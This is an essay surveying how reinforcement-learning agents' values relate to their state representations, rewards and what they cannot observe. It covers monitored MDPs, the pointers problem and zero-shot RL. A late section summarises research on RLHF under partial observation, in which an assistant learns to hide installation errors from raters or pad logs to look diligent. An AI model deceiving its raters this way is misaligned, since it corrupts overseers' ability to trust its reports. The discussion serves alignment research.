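In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz makes the more moderate claim that a person's values lie partly in reward and partly in how the person divides up possibilities when planning. An example is Masha, who has given up the religious rules she grew up with but still plans her meals by asking "meat or dairy?" The distinction no longer matters according to her explicit values, but it still affects what she cooks.

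The opposing view is that such divisions merely reflect values located elsewhere. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* sets out how this would work. If c is a way of dividing the world into states, π_c the best plan that uses it, U the expected utility of that plan and C the cost of computing with c, then the value of the representation is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Suppose the best plan that separates only unspoiled food from spoiled food is worth 5.0, with a penalty of 0.2 for computation, while a plan that also separates fresh from stale is worth 5.1, with a penalty of 0.5. The coarser division is better because its net value is 4.8, compared with 4.6 for the finer one. The designer chooses the reward first, and the reward, the environment and the computation penalties then determine the states.

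One can also reason backwards from an agent's states to its reward. Aronowitz imagines three robots in the same hedge mazes. The one that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, the one that finds its way out needs only a floor plan, and the one that clears the paths needs to represent the weight of the obstacles. Someone who saw only their states could guess which robot had which job. The states would still not determine the reward uniquely, since the same division into states can be best for many different rewards.

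Aronowitz accepts this derivation for some artificial agents but rejects it for people, because human divisions have other sources. Almost everyone marks a new event when the action moves from indoors to outdoors. French speakers are more likely than German speakers to mark one when a moving figure changes direction, which fits how their languages use verbs of motion. Old values can also persist in memory, because rebuilding every division after each change of mind would take a lot of work and be risky. Current rewards therefore don't fully cause a person's states or contain all the information in them. Aronowitz concludes that the states are part of how people value things.

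The premises seem right, but the conclusion is less certain. A French speaker may notice changes of direction without caring about them, so an influence other than reward need not be a value. Masha's case would be better evidence, but Aronowitz knows of no experiment that has looked for past values in people's present states. We could also describe Masha as having secular values and an outdated habit of planning.

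The choice affects which part ought to change. Another character, Hamza, cares about birds but sorts windows by their number of panes, although their coating matters more to birds. If only explicit values count, he should change how he sorts windows. Aronowitz thinks Hamza is ambivalent and could resolve this by changing either his categories or his explicit values. An engineer who wants an agent's values to stay fixed has to rule out the second option.

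Learned agents can end up in Masha's position. Bisimulation and MuZero both shape an agent's internal states around a reward, so if a designer replaces the reward but keeps the encoder, the old reward still determines which situations the agent can tell apart.

### Coherence instead of reward

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, also deny that reward is enough to explain how agents build states, but they do not propose goals instead. They start from worlds where the current observation is not Markov. An agent can build a better state internally, or it can rearrange the world so that it needs less memory. For example, people write addresses in notebooks, and expert Tetris players physically rotate pieces they could rotate mentally.

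The agent in the loading corridor, which cannot see whether it is carrying anything, could do the same by raising a flag whenever it picks up a load. Its reward depends on whether it is carrying a load, and the flag would make that part of its current observation.

Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that raising a flag leads to more reward later, but argue that reward is not the principle that drives such actions. The benefit comes long after the action, and standard learning rules treat the missing information as noise, so an agent learning from reward alone would discover the flag only by luck. They propose a second drive, coherence, which they describe as a resonant coupling between agent and environment.

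To express it mathematically, they replace the real numbers in the value function with complex numbers, each of which has a size and an angle. If w is the agent's weight on a feature φ of its environment, and their angles differ by d, the product is

|w| × |φ| × (cos d + i sin d)

The real part is the value, and the imaginary part measures how confused the agent is. With sizes of 1 and angles 60 degrees apart, the value is 0.5 and the confusion is 0.87. When the angles match, the value rises to 1 and the confusion falls to 0.

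Harutyunyan and colleagues present this as a conceptual sketch, with no algorithm or experiment. In the example, the agent can double the value by changing how it sees its environment, even though nothing in the world has changed. That may be acceptable in a value function, which guides action, but it would be a serious fault in the values themselves, since an agent could then rate spoiled food more highly by looking at it differently.

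They also object to the idea of partial observability because it assumes a perfect hidden state that exists independently of the agent. They hold that no reality independent of the agent is relevant to its experience. Our test for fixed values assumes such a reality, and that assumption seems right whenever someone other than the agent will eat the food.

### States learned without any reward

The strongest argument for choosing states first comes from zero-shot reinforcement learning. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the aim of this approach as an agent that performs optimally on any reward function it receives after training, with no further training or planning.

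One way to do this is to learn how often the agent will visit each state. The successor measure M(s, a, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits discounted, if the agent starts in s, takes action a and then follows a given policy. In the food store, with its condition visible, waiting as the only action and a discount of 0.9, the measure is:

| Starting condition | Visits to "sound" | Visits to "spoiled" |
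|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Spoiled | 0 | 10 |

To evaluate a starting condition, we multiply each entry in its row by the reward for that state and add the results. A reward of 1 for sound food gives 5.26 and 0, the values we found earlier. A composter who assigns the 1 to spoiled food instead gets 4.74 and 10 from the same table. This is why *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) calls the successor measure sufficient for all tasks at once, and why *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes reusing it by changing only the reward.

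If the dynamics change, the agent has to relearn the table, but the designer's reward can stay the same.

A table for a realistic world would be far too large, so forward-backward representations compress it into two sets of vectors. The backward vector B(s′) summarises "the possible routes to" state s′ (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), and the forward vector F summarises the future that follows from a state and an action. Their product approximates M, after a correction for how common s′ is in the data. When a designer supplies a reward r, the agent averages r(s) × B(s) over states to get a task vector z, then takes the action whose F has the largest product with z.

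Earlier methods required someone to choose the relevant features before training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that forward-backward representations remove this requirement and can in theory represent any reward function. But when these representations use vectors of limited length, *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the guarantee only for rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features.

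Suppose a store can hold sound, rotten or fermented food, and each state gets a vector of two numbers. If the agent's rewards are weighted sums of those numbers, they can vary in only two independent ways, while arbitrary rewards on three states can vary in three. If training gives rotten and fermented food the same vector, every reward the agent can represent must treat them alike. The training objective and the data produce that indifference without anyone choosing it. The survey also lists access to a good exploration policy among the assumptions these methods may need, so states the agent seldom visits may be poorly represented.

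These methods also begin with a set of states. Under partial observability, the agent first has to construct those states from its history. So the successor measure shows that one set of states can serve many goals, but it doesn't determine which set to use.

### Does reward teach the state?

If goals shape states, we might expect an agent trained on a reward to learn the states the reward depends on. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this on finite automata, small machines that move from one state to another with each symbol. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but never the state, and it gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the machine accepts if the total number of 1s is even.

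The agent could track the state exactly by counting, so the task tests memory rather than belief under uncertainty. Because the automaton is known, Allchin could compute the best achievable reward and use a linear probe to check whether the network encoded the true state. The same kind of recurrent network learned the state perfectly when trained on the correct answers, so any failure when trained on reward came from learning rather than from an inability to represent the state.

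The table compares a deliberately weak training algorithm with a stronger one. Reward is a fraction of the best achievable, and the last column shows how far the probe outperformed a baseline that always guesses the most common state. In the second task, the symbols must form a binary number divisible by 3.

| Task and training | Reward | Reward from random play | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
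| Parity, weak | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Parity, stronger | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Divisible by 3, weak | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Divisible by 3, stronger | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The probe detected no information about the state in the weakly trained agents, but these agents also earned no more reward than random play. Stronger training increased both the reward and the probe's gain, though the gain stayed well below its ceiling of about 0.46 for parity and 0.60 for divisibility. Five times as much weak training raised the reward to 0.95 and the gain to 0.34 on divisibility, but improved neither on parity.

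Allchin then trained agents on 153 new automata. The agent failed to learn the state adequately in 106 of them, and it still earned at least 85% of the best reward in only 2 of those. Agents therefore rarely succeeded here by a shortcut, without learning the state. On a task where the string had to end in 1000, however, the probe's gain was 0.62 but the reward was only 0.41, so the network encoded the state and still acted badly.

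Failure was most common in automata where no symbol ever merges two states (86 out of 103). In the parity task, a single random symbol later in the episode makes an even and an odd total equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about an earlier choice. Allchin proves that if later actions don't depend on what has happened, the learning signal for a choice shrinks at least as fast as the chance that the agent controls every later step. With ten steps to go, that chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The bound may not hold for an agent that reacts to later symbols, so it is only a possible explanation for the failures.

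Better observations helped more than reward did. On a counter with five states, Allchin added a signal that revealed the state about one time in ten and was otherwise noise. The probe's gain was 0.14 when the signal was pure noise and 0.38 when it was informative. Training the agent to predict the informative signal raised the gain further, to 0.47. On the simpler tasks, training the agent to predict the ordinary symbols had not helped.

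These automata are tiny, and the results depend on the training algorithm. Even so, the results are evidence against relying on reward to produce the states that values need. They also give some support to Harutyunyan and colleagues' complaint about delayed reward, although the remedy here was ordinary prediction rather than coherence. Amir and colleagues could reply that a single number at the end of an episode conveys a goal poorly. They predict that an agent with a detailed representation of its goal would learn such tasks faster than one that optimises reward. Parity would be a good test of this because its goal divides completed experiences into just two telic states, but nobody seems to have tried it.

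### What a division into states settles

Choosing an agent's states limits which values it can have but doesn't fully determine them. Suppose an agent has one state for fresh or stale food and another for fermented or rotten food. A designer can rank either state above the other, but the agent must be indifferent between fresh and stale food, and between fermented and rotten food.

Splitting a state doesn't have to change any values, because both parts can inherit the original state's value. Other changes to the states do change values. If the agent replaces its two states with "safe to eat" and "unsafe", stale and fermented food share a state, so the agent can't keep valuing one at 1 and the other at 0. Merging states with different values has the same effect.

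A designer who is unsure what to value therefore has a reason to start with finer states than the current values require, and to learn them from prediction instead of reward. The extra distinctions take more memory and computation, and a method that scores states by their usefulness for the present reward tends to remove them. The choice of sensors has also already limited which differences the learned states can record.

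## Can values concern what is never observed?

People often care about things they will never see. Someone may hope that a relative who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even with no prospect of finding out. Some researchers want to restrict an artificial agent's values to differences it could detect, so that it can learn from its mistakes. Others object that such an agent could not share many ordinary human concerns.

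### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is under way in a distant country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. Pictures of other worlds show mass graves, mostly in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

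The AI has learned how good each world looks to the person, but the person cares about how good each world actually is. In the standard model of a rational agent, utility is a function of latent variables, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility given its data. The agent's choices reveal only this expected utility, and they can't show how much the agent values the happiness of people its choices never affect.

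We could tell the AI to serve the person's actual utility instead of the estimate. But that utility depends on latents in the person's own model, and Wentworth lists several ways in which this can go wrong:

- The latent may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the world. A person may value the happiness of ghosts.
- The person may never have estimated it. People can value the happiness of a stranger they have never thought about.
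- The person's observations may not determine it. A smile in a photograph may be a grimace of pain.
- The person's model may simply predict badly, in which case an AI that adopts it will make bad plans.

The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, each latent corresponds to in the world or in another model. Wentworth expects some latents, such as "tree", to have counterparts even in an alien's model, because the patterns they capture help anyone make predictions.

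Demski restates the problem using depression as an example. People treat depression as a single hidden condition, but an AI might model only a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. Demski suggests that the AI use whichever model people believe tracks depression best, much as a patient may trust a psychiatrist's judgement without being able to reproduce it. It should not fall back on the cruder human model or settle for convincing people that they are cured. People have to expect the AI's estimates to match the truth, because an AI that only had to match people's own estimates could succeed by fooling them.

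In a review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy called the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had asked nearly the same thing about a single agent that changes its model. Kosoy also thought the essay overlooked that people are still learning. On this view, a person's world model is better seen as a starting set of hypotheses than as one fixed description.

### Four degrees of observability

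How serious the problem is depends on whether the agent could ever find out. Suppose the food store has a second compartment, whose food a traveller will take away and eat.

| When the agent can find out | Example | What can carry a value for it |
|---|---|---|
| Now | A window shows the food | Any of the carriers |
| At a cost | Opening the compartment lets in warm air | Predictions of what opening it would show; latents of a model trained on some openings |
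| Only later, or through others | The traveller writes a month afterwards | Predictions that include the letter; latents trained on such letters; natural latents, if the fact leaves traces in several places |
| By no experiment | The compartment is sealed and the traveller never writes | Hidden states that someone has listed in advance |

States built from recent observations can carry a value about a fact that is hard to observe, or observed only later, if those observations already determine the fact. Groups of states that behave alike can carry any of these values, but only after someone has defined the reward on finer states. Predictions work well for facts that are hard to observe, because Kosoy's instrumental rewards depend on what a test would show, whether or not the agent runs it.

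Delayed observation slows learning but doesn't make it impossible. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025), the agent sees the state and its total reward so far only at certain moments or when an episode ends. The paper compares the agent with the best policy under the same limits, because the agent's shortfall against one that sees everything can grow with every episode.

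If other people know a fact but never pass it on, the agent is no better off than if nobody knew. The traveller will soon find out whether the food was sound, but the agent has no test that would reveal it.

### Food that the agent cannot check

The lamp still responds to the first compartment, with the same probabilities as before. A switch now controls the cooling of the sealed second compartment. In one position, the food there spoils with probability 0.1 per step, as in the first compartment, and in the other it spoils at once. Under hypothesis A, the compartment is cooled when the switch is up, and under hypothesis B, when the switch is down.

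The food starts out sound, and each step it stays sound is worth 1 to the traveller. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct position is worth 5.26 and the wrong one is worth 1.

As in Kosoy's example with two actions, no experiment can tell the hypotheses apart, because both assign the same probability to any given sequence of lamp colours, wherever the agent sets the switch. An agent that starts with even odds therefore still has even odds after a million readings, and each switch position has an expected value of 0.5 × 5.26 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.13.

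An agent that starts 80% confident in A expects 4.41 from "up" and 1.85 from "down", so it turns the switch up. One that starts 80% confident in B turns it down, and neither agent will ever observe evidence that would change its mind.

A single informative observation would resolve the uncertainty. If the agent could read a thermometer in the compartment before the food arrived, the reading would be worth up to 5.26 − 3.13 = 2.13. Observing the reward would also be enough. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) explains that two models that differ only in reward become distinguishable when the agent's observations include the reward, provided that its policy tries the actions on which the models differ.

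Without any such observation, the agent's predictive state is the same under A and B, so a reward defined on predictions must be the same for both. An agent with a list of hidden states can value the traveller's food directly, but its choice then depends entirely on its initial beliefs.

### Learning when the reward is hidden

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study a milder version of this problem, in which the agent sees the state of the world but not always the reward. Their example is a household robot. Spilling water is bad whether or not the owner is at home, but the owner can complain only when present.

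The framework separates the environment, which produces a true reward at every step, from a monitor, which either passes that reward on or returns a blank. The agent has to maximise the true rewards, including those it never sees, plus any rewards or penalties from monitoring. The robot can therefore learn that the owner's absence changes the feedback it gets about a spill, not how bad the spill is.

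They compared several learning rules on a grid of nine cells, where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering a penalty cell and −0.2 for asking to see the reward. One agent treated unseen rewards as 0. It walked across the penalty cells without asking to see the reward, much as the AI in Wentworth's example learned to prefer genocides that nobody reports. Another agent learned only from steps where it saw the reward, so it asked to see it at every step. A third filled in each unseen reward with the average it had seen for the same state and action. It found the best policy in all three versions of the task.

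Parisi and colleagues prove that this last method converges to the best policy under three conditions: the agent can keep returning to every state, every reward is visible in some circumstances, and the monitor never reports a false reward. This is encouraging for values that concern things the agent usually can't see, because seeing them sometimes is enough if the reward does not depend on whether anyone is watching.

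An agent also has to explore differently when observing a reward carries a penalty. Many algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they give untried options high value estimates until experience corrects them. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show how this fails in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away. The agent can learn a coin's value only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with high estimates for both coins. It collects the nearer one without seeing a reward, so it never corrects its estimate. It never presses the button either, because its estimates already reflect the penalty. Parisi and colleagues instead have the agent go directly to the state-action pair it has tried least. The agent does this less often as it gains experience, and they prove that it converges to the best policy.

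An agent may also observe rewards during training but not after deployment. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) considers an action that yields either 4 units of one good and none of another, or the reverse. A learned reward model predicts the average, 2 units of each. If the designer wants a balance between the two goods, an agent that relies on this prediction will treat every outcome as balanced when none is. The paper shows that the best policy without observed rewards differs from the best policy with them, and recommends training on the predicted rewards if the true ones won't be observable after deployment.

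### Rewards that never appear

The sealed compartment violates the condition that every reward must be visible in some circumstances. Parisi and colleagues call two problems indistinguishable if, whatever the agent does, every record of observations has the same probability in both. A problem is solvable if a single policy is optimal for every problem indistinguishable from it. The problem of the traveller's food is not solvable, because the optimal action is "up" in A and "down" in B.

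For such problems, they suggest choosing the policy with the best worst-case result across the indistinguishable problems. In our example, that policy is to choose the position by coin toss, which has an expected value of 3.13 under both hypotheses, while either fixed position might be worth only 1.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that assumes any reward it has never observed is as low as possible. This pessimism alone would keep the agent from trying to observe those rewards, so the algorithm reserves some episodes solely for that purpose. The paper also gives the first bound on how many steps an agent needs in these problems. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest chance of seeing an observable reward, so rewards that appear 5% of the time may take about 20 times as long to learn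 as rewards that always appear.

One test includes cells with a penalty of 10 that the agent never observes. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells. The best earlier method kept entering them because nothing corrected its random initial estimate. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five.

This kind of pessimism would serve the traveller badly. If the agent assigns the lowest possible value to every outcome it can't see, no position of the switch looks better than any other. A tiny difference in electricity costs would then decide whether the food spoils.

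The alternative is to extend what the agent has learned elsewhere. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where only the left half was monitored. This problem is formally unsolvable because no data rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still watered both halves properly, since its neural network predicted similar rewards for similar plants.

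They then placed cacti in the unmonitored half only, where watering one would lose reward. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants there, even though it could observe that they were different. The same generalisation that had worked on one unsolvable problem failed on this one, and the robot had no way to tell the two cases apart.

Cautious robots did somewhat better. They chose actions that scored well under the most pessimistic models in a sample drawn from 500 reward models, each trained from a different random start. The ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar type of plant about four times per episode on average, with large differences between runs. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants slightly more. But this method detects a doubtful case only when the models' predictions differ, so it has no effect if all 500 are wrong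 about a plant in the same way.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

For many language models, the reward comes from people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of a model's behaviour, and training favours the behaviour they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens if these people see only part of that behaviour while the AI sees everything.

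Let G be the true total reward of a course of events, and G_obs the total that the rater expects after seeing part of it. Ordinary RLHF trains the AI to maximise the average of G_obs. The rater overestimates when G_obs is higher than G, and underestimates when it is lower. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, compared with the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy raises the average overestimate and looks better to the rater.
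- Overjustification: the policy lowers the average underestimate but earns less true reward.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −5. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance the assistant hid a failure, so the silent log scores −0.5. The assistant therefore learns to hide its failures. In another example, the rater dislikes long logs but suspects that a silent log means the assistant did nothing. The assistant then produces a long log to prove that it did the work.

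They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the AI sees the full state, the rater's observations are deterministic, and RLHF and the true objective favour different policies. For any policy, the average overestimate minus the average underestimate equals the policy's apparent reward minus its true reward. This difference is larger for the policy RLHF favours than for the truly best policy, because the RLHF policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, its average underestimate lower, or both.

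A learner can do better if it knows what the rater believes after each observation, but some ambiguity may remain. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it did. From the rater's comparisons, the learner can then recover only 0.9x + 0.1y, where x is the value of success with messages on and y is its value with messages off. If the true values are x = 5 and y = 1, the sum is 4.6. But x = 4 and y = 10 give the same sum, and an assistant trained on those values would suppress its messages. Lang and colleagues describe the full ambiguity as every change to G that comes from some reward function on states and leaves all the rater's expectations the same, up to a constant.

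They tested the idea with a simulated rater in four settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that modelled the rater's partial view found it in three. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain, so they attributed that success to luck. When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred G. They also suggest combining many cheap, partial evaluations with a few expensive ones in which the rater sees everything.

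Writing down a rater's beliefs about every possible state is unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore models the rater as having an ontology, made up of the features they think about, and beliefs about which features are present. The designer does not need to know that ontology exactly, because a richer model can serve equally well if a linear map translates its features into the rater's and agrees with the rater's beliefs. The paper proposes using large pretrained models to supply the features but only sketches how.

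*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) instead presents a method for learning a reward on belief states. It proves that, with high probability, the error in the value function stays below a single bound for every belief. This bound is useful when beliefs are accurate, but it would not help an agent with the wrong belief about the traveller's switch.

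The problem is likely to grow as AI agents take on longer tasks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from Lang and colleagues' result because human evaluators may lack the time and capacity to assess everything an agent does.

### Should values stop at what the agent can test?

The main argument for restricting values to testable differences is that the agent can then discover its mistakes. Kosoy's learning guarantees depend on this restriction. The restriction also protects the values from retraining, which could drop or reverse a latent for the traveller's food without making any prediction worse.

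The restriction excludes less than it first seems to. A distant genocide leaves graves and witnesses, so an agent that could travel or ask questions could test for it. The restriction matters more for agents with few possible actions. The food store's controller can't follow the traveller home, so on this view it has no reason to care about the meal.

We could widen the rule to cover anything that some person could observe. That would include the traveller's meal again, but the agent can't run other people's tests, so the rule would no longer guarantee learning. It would also still exclude facts that leave no trace, such as what someone felt while dying alone. Many people would think it wrong to give such feelings no weight.

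Those who reject the restriction can reply that people rely on prior beliefs all the time. If the first compartment's switch cools when it is up, the controller has some reason to think the second one does too. This inference assumes that the same builder wired both compartments alike. No lamp reading can test that assumption, but it is sensible, and acting on it is much better for the traveller than indifference.

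Kosoy has outlined a way to give an agent values about things it never observes. The designer starts with a model that lists the hidden states and their rewards but leaves some of the dynamics unspecified. Each more detailed hypothesis has a map from its states to those of the first model and inherits their rewards through it, as in Armstrong's refactorings. The agent can then assign values to hidden states under every hypothesis it considers, without knowing which hypothesis is true. Kosoy leaves open what the agent is guaranteed to learn when it cannot distinguish two hypotheses.

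If values depend on prior beliefs, someone has to choose the beliefs. Demski argues that an AI acting for a person should adopt that person's prior as well as their values. Otherwise it may make plans that the person has good reason to distrust, even if it has their values exactly right. Because many human beliefs are poor, Demski proposes using the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, though nobody yet knows how to extract them.

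Relying on prior beliefs seems to me better than ignoring someone's interests, but the designer should state those beliefs openly instead of leaving them to how a network happens to generalise. The controller's builder could write down "both switches cool when up", and a technician with access to the second compartment could check it before the first delivery.
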